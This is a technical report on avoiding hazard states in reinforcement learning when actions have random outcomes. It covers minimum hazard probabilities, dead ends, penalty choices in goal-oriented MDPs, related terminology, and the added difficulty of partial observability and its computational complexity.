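# Avoiding Hazards in Reinforcement Learning When Actions Have Uncertain Outcomes

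## Agents, hazards and chance outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make a series of decisions by acting and observing the results. The agent may be a robot, the software that steers a car or a program that plays a game, and everything it acts upon is its environment. After each action the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns to increase its total reward. Designers like the method because they do not have to specify the right action for every situation in advance. However, an agent that learns by trial and error will try some bad actions, and even a fully trained agent may take an action with a small chance of disaster if the reward is high enough.

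Safe reinforcement learning tries to deal with this by adding safety to the usual objective. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), this is typically done through constraints on the agent's behaviour or on what happens in its environment. This report covers one problem within the field. An agent can know exactly where it is, understand its environment perfectly and still run into a hazard, because the same action in the same situation does not always have the same result. On an icy road, for example, the same pressure on the brake pedal can stop a car at one junction and send it sliding through the next.

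### States, actions and policies

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, define it by a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a transition function. The transition function gives the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that the next state is s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Where the past does matter, as with brakes that have been heating up on a long descent, the designer can include it in the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this is always possible in principle.

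A common teaching example is *Frozen Lake*, from the Gymnasium library of standard test environments. A player crosses a grid of ice, four squares by four in the small version, from one corner to the opposite one. Some squares are holes, and falling into one ends the attempt. The state is the player's square, which the player always knows. Because the ice is slippery, by default a move goes in the intended direction or to either side of it, with probability 1/3 each. The player's choice of action determines which squares the move can lead to, and chance determines which of them the player reaches. For example, the square just to the right of the start has a hole directly below it. A player who tries to move right from there has a 1/3 chance of falling in, but one who tries to move up, against the edge of the map, cannot fall in on that move because a slip can only go left or right.

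A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. "Slow down whenever the road is wet" is a simple policy for a driver. Many policies depend only on the current state. Others also use the history or the number of steps that have gone by, and under some the agent chooses at random between actions with set probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often after multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth only 0.86 now. Discounting affects safety because it shrinks the penalty for a crash 15 steps ahead by the same proportion.

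The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent must stay safe. It might be a single flight for a delivery drone or the whole working life of a lift, and in theory it is often infinite. Gymnasium ends each attempt at the small version of Frozen Lake after 100 moves. Risk accumulates over the horizon, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure at every step gives a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a thousand steps.

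When outcomes depend on chance, a designer usually has to set a risk tolerance, written p, which is the largest acceptable probability of reaching a hazard state. The makers of a toy robot might accept one fall in twenty, but nobody would accept the same risk of a crash in an aircraft. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the agent to remain in a set of safe states over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk tolerance. The meaning of δ varies between papers. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026), δ is instead the required probability of safety, so a risk tolerance of one percent is δ = 0.01 in the first paper and δ = 0.99 in the second.

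An example adapted from the latter paper shows how policy, horizon and risk tolerance interact. In a certain state, the agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or gamble. Each gamble has a 0.9 probability of changing nothing and a 0.1 probability of ending the episode, with 5 percent of endings in the hazard and the rest at the goal. The designer tolerates a hazard probability of 4 percent, and the horizon is infinite. If the policy depends only on the current state and gambles at all, the agent will keep gambling until it reaches the goal or the hazard. The hazard probability is then 5 percent, which exceeds the tolerance, so the only acceptable policy of this kind is to wait forever, and the agent never reaches the goal. If the policy can also depend on the number of steps taken, the agent can gamble up to fifteen times and then stop. This gives a hazard probability of 0.05 × (1 −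 0.9¹⁵), just under 4 percent, and the agent reaches the goal about three times in four. The paper proves that the difference between the two kinds of policy in the probability of reaching the goal can be arbitrarily close to one.

### Three things an agent may not know

Murphy models an environment as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is s′ = M(s, a, ε). The next state s′ depends on the current state s, the action a and random noise ε. An agent always knows its own action, but it may not know some or all of the rest, and each gap in its knowledge creates a different problem.

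An agent may not know the outcome of its action because of chance in the strict sense, meaning noise that takes effect only after the agent has chosen. Badings and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that accelerates with a fixed force but does not reach the same speed every time, because of effects too complicated to determine. Studying the car further would not help much. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of the video game Tetris, in which a player who knows the program completely still cannot predict the shape of the next piece.

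An agent may not know the current state because it receives only signals about it, a condition called partial observability. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. It could see a door from many different places, each requiring a different move. Such an agent has to work with a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the states it may be in.

The agent may also not know the transition probabilities, which is called model uncertainty. Badings and colleagues describe a car whose mass is somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The mass affects how the car responds to the engine, but without further information there is no reason to think one value more likely than another. Weighing the car would remove this uncertainty. Model uncertainty and chance often occur together. A driver on an unfamiliar icy road does not know whether the car will slide this time,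 or how often cars slide on such a road. With practice, the driver can learn how often the car slides but still be unable to predict the next slide.

*Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) uses nearly the same division, into outcome, state and model uncertainty, and adds a fourth category, the behaviour of other agents. In its example of a system that warns pilots of a possible collision, state and outcome uncertainty occur together. The state is uncertain because transponders give the positions of other aircraft with limited accuracy, and the outcome is uncertain because the system cannot predict exactly how quickly or firmly its own pilots will follow the advice.

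Much of the literature uses a coarser division into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. These terms fit chance and model uncertainty well enough but fit partial observability poorly. Badings and colleagues count sensor noise as aleatoric because it is random, although it leaves the robot unsure where the obstacles are. A method for "aleatoric uncertainty" may therefore deal with slippery floors, poor sensors, or both.

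### What counts as a hazard

The word "hazard" also varies in meaning. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of its use. It reviews 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning published between January 2017 and August 2022, and sorts the 178 separate risks in their problems into 13 types. The most common type, with 36 cases, is the hazard state, which the agent should avoid but can enter, incurring a penalty, and then leave to continue its task. Death states are next, with 32 cases, and an agent that enters one has failed.

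Both uses are easy to find elsewhere. In the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), "hazards" are areas of the floor that incur a cost when a simulated robot enters them. The cliff in Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* is a hazard of the same kind. An agent that steps into it loses 100 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary step, and the episode ends only at the goal. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) instead treats every unsafe state as a sink, a state the agent cannot leave, on the grounds that a collision is an irreversible failure. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) use "unsafe" for both. One of their test problems is an island where stepping into the water ends the episode. In another, a robot may incur costs in forbidden areas as long as the expected total stays below 10.

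If a hazard only carries a penalty, a designer can weigh the number of visits against what the agent gains from them, but if a single entry is a failure, the designer needs to know the probability of ever entering. From here on, unless otherwise noted, "hazard state" means a state where a single entry is a failure, which Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call a "death state". Entering one need not destroy the real system. If a designer considers even one entry unacceptable, the model can treat the hazard as absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves it, even if a real robot could drive out again, because this doesn't change the probability of ever entering.

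The third type in the mapping, with 22 cases, is the random transition, in which an action sometimes has a different result from the intended one because the floor is slippery or the controls are imprecise. The researchers note that random transitions alone do the agent no harm, since it drifts off course and steers back. They become dangerous when combined with death states. On a lake that isn't slippery, an agent that has learned where the holes are can avoid them every time, so it risks falling in only while it is still learning. On a slippery lake, an agent that knows the map perfectly can still slip into a hole from some squares.

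The mapping also shows roughly how much attention this combination gets. Of the 178 risks, 90 came only from the agent's ignorance and would go away with enough experience, while the other 88 also involved chance. There were only two cases of hidden states. These counts reflect what researchers chose to put into their experiments, so they are poor evidence of the dangers real systems meet. Simple grid worlds appeared in 26 of the 72 papers, and 67 of the risks had no real-world consequence. Of the 143 risks whose frequency could be estimated, only four fell between one and ten percent, and none fell below one percent. Car and aircraft manufacturers have to worry about events much rarer than these.

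### A vehicle near an edge

Most of the calculations that follow use one small example. A vehicle is d steps from an edge, where d is a whole number that the vehicle observes exactly. The edge, at position 0, is the only hazard state. At each step the vehicle can choose "continue", which moves it one step closer, or "brake", which stops it permanently with probability 0.8. If braking fails, the vehicle slides one step closer and can choose again unless it has reached the edge.

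| Action at distance d | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The vehicle is at distance d − 1 | 1 |
| Brake | The vehicle stops for good | 0.8 |
| Brake | The vehicle is at distance d − 1 | 0.2 |

A slide when braking at one position does not change the probability of a slide when braking at the next. Once the vehicle has stopped, it is safe no matter how long the horizon is.

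The only unknown is whether the brake will hold this time. If fog hid the edge, d would also be uncertain, and the example would become one of partial observability. New tyres of unknown grip would make the figure of 0.8 uncertain, which would be model uncertainty. Without these complications, the danger comes only from chance and the choice of when to brake.

If safety were all that mattered, the vehicle would brake at once. But it may have a reason to go closer, such as a load to deliver near the edge. The designer then needs to know the chance that the vehicle ever reaches position 0 from a given distance if it acts as safely as possible from there on. The designer also needs to know how far the vehicle can continue before it has to brake, if the highest acceptable hazard probability is p.

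## When a hazard can no longer be avoided

The vehicle's designer needs to know the minimum hazard probability, V_min(s), which is the lowest probability of ever reaching a hazard state that any policy can achieve from state s. A careless policy may be much more likely to reach a hazard, but V_min is a minimum over all policies, so it depends only on the state and the environment. People also often confuse two meanings of "unavoidable".

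### Calculating the minimum hazard probability

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain V_min from a recursion, a rule that links the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it. In a hazard state, V_min is 1. In every other state,

V_min(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_min(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, one multiplies the V_min of every possible next state by the probability of landing there and adds up the results. The smallest of these totals is the V_min of the current state.

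For the vehicle, V_min(0) = 1 at the edge, and a vehicle that has stopped for good has a value of 0. One step from the edge, continuing leads straight over it, while braking gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so V_min(1) = 0.2. Two steps away, continuing gives a hazard probability of 0.2, while braking gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Three steps away, the minimum is 0.008. In general, V_min(d) = 0.2^d, because a vehicle that starts braking d steps away goes over the edge only if its brakes fail d times in a row.

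The same calculation identifies the safest actions, which are those that do not raise the minimum hazard probability on average. Three steps from the edge, braking leaves an average of 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, the same as before, while continuing raises it to 0.04.

The action with the lowest immediate risk is not always a safest action. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) includes a small model that illustrates this if we treat one of its end states as a hazard. The agent has two actions. The first leads to the hazard with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a state from which the agent can avoid the hazard forever. The second leads to the hazard with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the agent to the same choice. An agent that always chooses the second action will eventually reach the hazard with probability one. The best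 it can do is take the first action immediately, so V_min is 0.5.

Forejt and colleagues also point out that a policy with no randomness and no memory can always achieve the minimum. The gambling agent in the previous section had to count its steps because its task was to reach a goal while staying within a limit on risk. An agent that only has to avoid a hazard can ignore the past and take a safest action in each state, and it can put off the hazard forever without harm. The same method can fail for an agent that has to reach a goal, because it may keep waiting at no risk, with its chance of success intact, and never set off.

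The recursion can have several solutions. A stopped vehicle stays stopped, so the recursion only requires its value to equal itself, which is true of any number. If we give the stopped state a value of 0.5, the recursion produces 0.6 at one step from the edge, which satisfies the recursion but is wrong. Giving every state a value of 1 satisfies the recursion in any MDP. The true V_min is the smallest solution. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that the spurious solutions often come from parts of the model in which the process can remain forever. Forejt and colleagues remove them by finding the states where V_min is 0 and fixing their values, which leaves only one solution.

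Another way to find the smallest solution is to start with 0 everywhere outside the hazard and apply the recursion repeatedly. After n rounds, this gives the smallest achievable chance of reaching the hazard within n steps. The values rise towards V_min, so a designer who stops too early will underestimate the danger. After two rounds, for example, a vehicle three steps from the edge still has a value of 0. Chatterjee and colleagues give a test for a proposed upper limit: if applying the recursion once raises none of the proposed values, none of them is below V_min. The guess 0.3^d passes because the recursion turns it into the smaller number 0.2 × 0.3^(d−1), so a designer can rely on it as an upper limit even though it overstates the risk.

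### Two meanings of "unavoidable"

An "unavoidable" hazard can be one that no policy can rule out (V_min > 0) or, in a much stronger sense, one that no policy has any chance of escaping (V_min = 1).

The vehicle can never be sure of avoiding the hazard, however far away it is, because its brakes might fail every time. But ten steps from the edge, the chance of this is about one in ten million, and few people would call the vehicle doomed. Now suppose that ice covers positions 1 and 2, and that brakes never hold on ice. Both actions then move the vehicle one step closer to the edge, so positions 1 and 2 are dead ends, where the vehicle has not yet gone over but will whatever it does. At position 3 it can still brake, with a 0.2 chance of sliding onto the ice, so V_min(3) = 0.2.

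| Distance from the edge | V_min on the normal surface | V_min with ice on positions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.04 |

A dead end can look harmless, just as an intensive-care patient can be stable for now even though no treatment can help. The ice also raises the risk at positions outside it. At position 3, the surface is unchanged, but the hazard is 25 times more likely because the vehicle has lost two later chances to stop.

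The two meanings are easy to confuse because they coincide when every action has only one possible result. In that case, the agent either can avoid the hazard forever or cannot, so V_min is always 0 or 1. Definitions written for such systems can become ambiguous when applied to systems with uncertain outcomes.

### Certainty and probability one

If V_min is 0 in a finite MDP, some policy avoids the hazard in every possible case, not only with probability one. The two claims can differ in general. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin forever will get heads at some point with probability one, although an endless run of tails is possible. They are equivalent here because any sequence of events that a policy allows and that ends in the hazard has finitely many steps, each with a positive probability, so the whole sequence has a positive probability too. A policy whose hazard probability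 is 0 therefore allows no such sequence.

*Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen and van den Bogaard, 2022) records this as a known result and adds a third condition that picks out the same states, which is that policies can bring the probability of safety as close to 1 as desired. This equivalence depends on the MDP being finite. Suppose an operator may set the vehicle down at any distance from the edge, with no upper limit. Choosing a longer distance can make the risk as small as desired, but never 0. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many policies without memory or randomness, and one of them achieves the lowest risk any policy can achieve. If that risk isn't 0, no policy can get arbitrarily close to 0.

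Dead ends are different because they concern reaching a state, so the coin example applies. Suppose a machine cannot be switched off and breaks down with probability 0.01 at each step. Its V_min is 1, but there is no step by which it must have broken down, and it could in principle run forever. On average it will run for 100 steps. The horizon matters a great deal, because the chance of a breakdown over ten steps is below 10 percent. A machine that will eventually fail with probability 1 may therefore still be good enough for a short job.

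Whether a state's V_min is exactly 0 or exactly 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) restates the same fact for the states from which an agent can achieve safety, or reach a goal, with probability one. Forejt and colleagues give procedures for finding both sets of states. The procedure for V_min of 0 starts with a set containing only the hazard. It adds every state in which all the available actions have some chance of leading into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states left outside have a V_min of 0. For the vehicle, this adds position 1, then position 2 and so on, and leaves only the stopped vehicle outside.

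We can find the dead ends by starting with the set that this procedure produced and removing every state with an action that may lead out of the set, repeating until nothing changes. On the normal surface, this removes every position except the edge, because the brakes may hold. With the ice, the edge and positions 1 and 2 stay in the set, while position 3 and the positions behind it drop out.

These classifications therefore stay the same even when the estimated probabilities are far off. If the brakes held only once in a hundred attempts everywhere, the vehicle would still have no dead ends, although its hazard probability one step from the edge would be 0.99. The classification is of limited use to a designer because it puts a vehicle that is almost sure to crash in the same category as one with a risk of one in ten million. It also depends on whether the model includes very rare events.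 If the brakes hold on ice once in a million attempts, positions 1 and 2 are technically no longer dead ends. For most practical decisions, the designer needs the value of V_min.

### When the agent also has a goal

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied agents that must reach a goal as well as avoid hazards. They started from the stochastic shortest path problem, in which every action has a cost and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard version assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state. This assumption excludes many realistic cases, such as an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm or a robot that has to work near a staircase.

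Kolobov and colleagues use "dead end" for a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. This is slightly different from a state from which a hazard is certain. A robot with a flat battery in an empty corridor is at a dead end, but it may be in no danger. If every attempt eventually ends at the goal or in a hazard state, missing the goal means reaching a hazard, so the two definitions agree on every state outside the hazard itself.

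Dead ends are called avoidable if some policy reaches the goal with probability one from the agent's starting state. Minimising expected cost still makes sense here, because a policy that risks a dead end has an infinite expected cost, while a policy that avoids them all has a finite one. However, an algorithm that updates the costs of all states until they settle will never finish, because the costs of dead ends keep growing. Algorithms that search outward from the starting state can handle this, because they stop exploring a dead end once its estimated cost is high enough.

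Dead ends are unavoidable when every policy has some chance of reaching one. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where no plan rules out a fatal accident. Suppose that one climber in a hundred dies on one route and half die on another. If death has an infinite cost, both routes have an infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs does not favor the safer one. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) reduces the problem to a single choice between an action that reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and one that reaches it with probability 3/4. The cost model has no solution because neither action is sure to succeed, but the best achievable probability of success is 3/4.

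An agent that considers only the probability of success has no reason to prefer the shorter of two routes that are both certain to reach the goal. In the same paper's example, one route takes a single step and the other passes through a long chain of states. Kolobov and colleagues therefore proposed two ways of handling unavoidable dead ends that both take costs into account.

One approach is to assign a finite penalty, D, to reaching a dead end. For example, a person might remember only on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket. A private jet would almost certainly arrive on time but is very expensive, and a cheap flight with a connection might arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the reasonable choice.

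A fixed penalty D for dead ends can rank states wrongly. Suppose a state has a single action, which costs 10.1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and to a dead end with probability 0.9. If D is 100, the expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, so a state from which the agent may still succeed looks worse than a dead end. A larger penalty doesn't help in the general version of this example, because the action's cost rises with it. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up and take the penalty D whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least D. No state's expected cost can then exceed D, and standard algorithms work again. Giving up is a natural option for the concert-goer, but for a vehicle sliding towards an edge it may exist only in the model.

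The other proposal keeps the infinite penalty and ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal. It uses cost only to choose between policies that are equally likely to succeed, and it counts only the cost of attempts that reach the goal. The algorithm first computes the highest achievable probability of success from each state, P*(s), and discards every action that cannot achieve it. It then replaces each remaining transition probability with P(s′ | s, a) × P*(s′) / P*(s), which is the probability of that transition given that the attempt succeeds. This removes dead ends, where P* is 0, and leaves an ordinary shortest path problem.

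A large enough finite penalty can lead to the same policy, and Kolobov and colleagues use a three-state model to show what happens when the penalty is too small. From the start state, a risky action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, while a reliable action costs 3 and always leads to the goal. With a dead-end penalty of D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the reliable action. An agent that minimises expected cost therefore has no reason to prefer certain success to a 50 percent chance of failure.

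Any penalty above 4 breaks the tie in favour of the reliable action. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this type has such a threshold, above which the finite penalty and the probability-first ranking give the same optimal policies. They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, though they think a suitable penalty is usually easy to guess. Rare failures make guessing harder. If the risky action in the example failed with probability q, the penalty would have to exceed 2/q, which is 200 for a failure rate of one in a hundred and two million for one in a million. A designer who doesn't know how rare the failures are can easily choose a penalty that is far too small.

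In their experiments, guessing the penalty worked well. On 21 problems from planning competitions, most with unavoidable dead ends, a penalty of 500 always produced a policy that was optimal under both criteria. Solving the problems with the finite penalty was also at least ten times faster. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed solution times by a factor of at most 1.5, but only because the software could recognise most dead ends immediately. With that feature switched off, the times rose by orders of magnitude. The probability-first method was slowest by comparison on problems where the agent could avoid every dead end, because it has to prove that success is certain, while the faster algorithms for ordinary shortest path problems assume it.

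Later researchers changed both parts of the probability-first ranking, which counts costs only on successful attempts. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes an alternative that also counts the costs of a failed attempt, up to the moment when the goal becomes unreachable. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that putting probability first can make an agent too cautious. Under a strict ranking, a policy that succeeds 99.91 percent of the time ranks above one that succeeds 99.9 percent, even if its cost is a thousand times as high. Otsubo instead looks for the lowest-cost policy among those whose probability of failure stays below a chosen limit.

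### Related terms in safe reinforcement learning

Research on safe reinforcement learning uses several names for dangerous states, and some similar names mean different things. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) use "error states" for the hazard states themselves, which are undesirable or dangerous to enter. They define "risk" as the probability of entering an error state under the policy the agent is following, so it can be much higher than V_min. For example, if the vehicle starts three steps from the edge and brakes only at the last position, its risk is 0.2, although V_min at the starting position is 0.008.

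In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to let an agent explore an industrial plant without damaging it. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy is guaranteed to avoid fatal transitions from there. If we treat fatal transitions as the hazard, V_min is above 0 in a supercritical state. In a critical state, the agent can still guarantee safety, but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

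They tested their method on a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, and too much humming damages the turbine. The controller can change the fuel setting, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.05 per step. A transition is fatal if its reward is below −1. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel setting, but never falls below a minimum level. Reaching a state with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1 earns a reward of about 3.2, close to the maximum of 3.6. Yet even if the controller then cuts the fuel by the full 0.05 at every step, the humming grows to 8.9 within six steps and the reward drops below −1.

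The simulated turbine has no randomness, so damage is certain from every supercritical state. When outcomes are uncertain, the same definition covers far more states. Every position of the braking vehicle is supercritical, even one a hundred steps from the edge, and only the stopped vehicle is safe. Hans and colleagues require exploration to begin in a safe state, so the moving vehicle could not begin exploring.

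In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. They assume that outcomes are not random, and they note that their definitions resemble those of Hans and colleagues. In an appendix, they outline a version for uncertain outcomes, in which a state is p-irrecoverable if the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at least p. The name can mislead, since an agent in a 0.01-irrecoverable state may have a 99 percent chance of staying safe. The definition also differs slightly from the risk tolerance used here, which accepts a hazard probability of exactly p. With p = 0.04, a vehicle two steps from the edge is just within the tolerance but counts as p-irrecoverable.

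| Term | Who uses it | Meaning in terms of V_min |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | Geibel and Wysotzki | The hazard state itself |
| Supercritical state | Hans and colleagues | V_min is above 0 |
| p-irrecoverable state | Thomas and colleagues | V_min is at least p |
| Irrecoverable state | Thomas and colleagues | V_min is 1 outside the hazard, with no randomness |
| Dead end | Kolobov and colleagues | The goal is out of reach; V_min is 1 if every attempt ends at the goal or in the hazard |

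Thomas and colleagues also calculated how large the penalty for reaching an unsafe state has to be. In their setting, an agent that reaches such a state receives −C at every step from then on. They assume that an agent in an irrecoverable state will reach an unsafe one within H steps, whatever it does. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max and the discount factor is γ, an optimal policy always chooses a safe action, where one exists, provided that C is greater than (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max. For this guarantee, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 if H is 10 and about 1.73 if H is 100. The penalty has to grow with H because discounting gives later penalties less weight.

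This argument fails when outcomes are uncertain. The appendix assumes that after any p-irrecoverable action the agent reaches an unsafe state within H steps with probability at least q, where q cannot be larger than p. The formula for the penalty C then divides by qγ^H − p, which is negative, and if rewards are never negative, no positive C satisfies the original condition. A large enough C always separates safe actions from unsafe ones when there is no randomness, because safe actions then never lead to the penalty. But when outcomes are random, an action just inside the tolerance still has a hazard probability of almost p, so raising C makes that action less attractive too.

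## Chance in outcomes compared with incomplete observation

So far the agent has always seen its state. The minimum hazard probability V_min relies on this, because a policy can then choose a different action in every state. Many real agents observe only part of their state. When one of them runs into a hazard, the cause may be a chance outcome of its action or the missing information. To tell these causes apart, a designer can ask whether the risk would disappear if the agent saw the true current state before every action.

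Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors. A hazard is behind one of them, and is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The floor is slippery, so the agent goes through the door it chose with probability 0.9 and through the other with probability 0.1. An agent that can see the hazard picks the safe door and meets the hazard with probability 0.1. An agent that cannot see it meets it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whether it picks the left door, the right door or one at random.

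Seeing the hazard would therefore reduce the blind agent's risk by 0.4. The remaining 0.1 comes from chance, and even an agent with perfect vision would face it. The designer can remove some or all of the 0.4 by letting the agent look before it acts. Reducing the 0.1 requires changing the world or the task, for example by making the floor drier.

A camera that identifies the correct door 80 percent of the time reduces the risk to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. A second independent reading of the same quality does not help on average. It either agrees with the first, and the agent makes the same choice as before, or contradicts it and leaves the agent guessing. With a third reading to break ties, the risk falls to about 0.18. Observing usually takes time or energy. *Approximation Algorithms for Solving Cost Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bayer, 1999) studies agents that incur a penalty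 for obtaining information about the state, and names two problems that any approximate method must solve: "how to act when lost and how to avoid getting lost".

Not seeing the state raises an agent's minimum hazard probability only if the safest action differs between the possible states. Suppose fog hides the braking vehicle's distance from the edge, which is one step with probability 0.1 and five steps with probability 0.9. If only safety matters, the vehicle should brake in both cases. Its hazard probability is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 0.02, and seeing the distance would not lower it.

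The distance does matter if the vehicle has a load to deliver near the edge. A controller that uses only the most likely distance calculates a risk of 0.0016 for continuing one step and then braking. The true risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016, or about 0.101, more than 60 times as high. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, warn that designers who wrongly assume a controller observes the full state may overestimate the probability that the system stays safe.

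### Beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds two things to an MDP: a set of signals that the agent may receive, and the probability O(z | s) of receiving signal z in state s. Since the agent does not see s, it summarises its past actions and signals in a belief b, where b(s) is the probability that the current state is s. After the agent takes action a and receives signal z, the new belief is

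b′(s′) = O(z | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / P(z | b, a),

where the sum runs over the states s the agent may have been in. The sum predicts where the action has taken the agent, and O(z | s′) gives more weight to the states that fit the signal. Dividing by P(z | b, a), the overall probability of receiving that signal, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the camera example, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side. A reading of "left" raises b, the agent's belief that the hazard is on the left, to 0.8. The lowest risk the agent can achieve without looking again is 0.1 + 0.8 × min(b, 1 − b), which is 0.5 when the agent considers both sides equally likely and 0.1 when it is certain.

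Chance in an action's outcome can also leave an agent unsure of its state afterwards, if it can't fully observe the result. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) describes a robot on a slippery grid. The robot starts in a known corner, and each move takes it one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. With perfect sensors, it would see after each move how far it had gone. With noisy sensors, it may be unsure of its position after a single move.

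A designer can treat each belief as a state in a larger MDP. Nothing is hidden in this MDP, because the agent always knows its own belief. The recursion for V_min still works if it averages over the signals the agent may receive next. But even a model with two states has infinitely many beliefs, so a computer cannot list them all.

The belief also has to account for past failures. It does so automatically if the hazard is absorbing, because an agent that has failed is still in the hazard state. If the agent can leave a hazard without noticing it, its current position may not indicate whether it failed earlier. Lesser and Oishi therefore track a different quantity that combines the likely current state with the probability that the system has stayed safe so far.

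### Memory and computation

An agent that sees its state needs no memory to minimise the hazard probability, but an agent with hidden states often does. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms that look identical, and always goes through the door it chooses. Only the left door is safe in the first room, and only the right door is safe in the second. If the agent remembers nothing, "always left" fails in the second room and "always right" fails in the first. Its best option is to choose left or right with equal probability in each room, which gets it through both safely one time in four. An agent that remembers whether it has already been through a door can always choose the safe one.

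Finding a policy is also fairly easy for agents that see the state. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds policies for many types of MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. This holds for V_min too. The model's size can still be a problem, since the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them.

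Hidden states make the computation much harder. Finding an optimal policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, according to *POMDP solution*, and most researchers believe such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, consider an infinite horizon and ask whether some policy avoids every hazard and reaches a goal with probability one. This question is EXPTIME-complete, so some cases must take exponential time. The policy may also need memory exponential in the number of states.

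If the designer accepts some risk over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. They proved the same for problems in which the agent has to avoid certain states, and published a longer account in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

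The proof starts from probabilistic automata, which move between states at random as they read a string of letters. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can always determine whether there is a string that such a machine accepts with a probability above a threshold. An agent that receives no signals faces the same problem, because its plan can only be a sequence of actions fixed in advance, like the letters of a string.

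*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that if any policy meets a required probability of safety below 100%, a controller with finite memory meets it too. A program that tests larger and larger controllers will therefore eventually find one that works, if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end.

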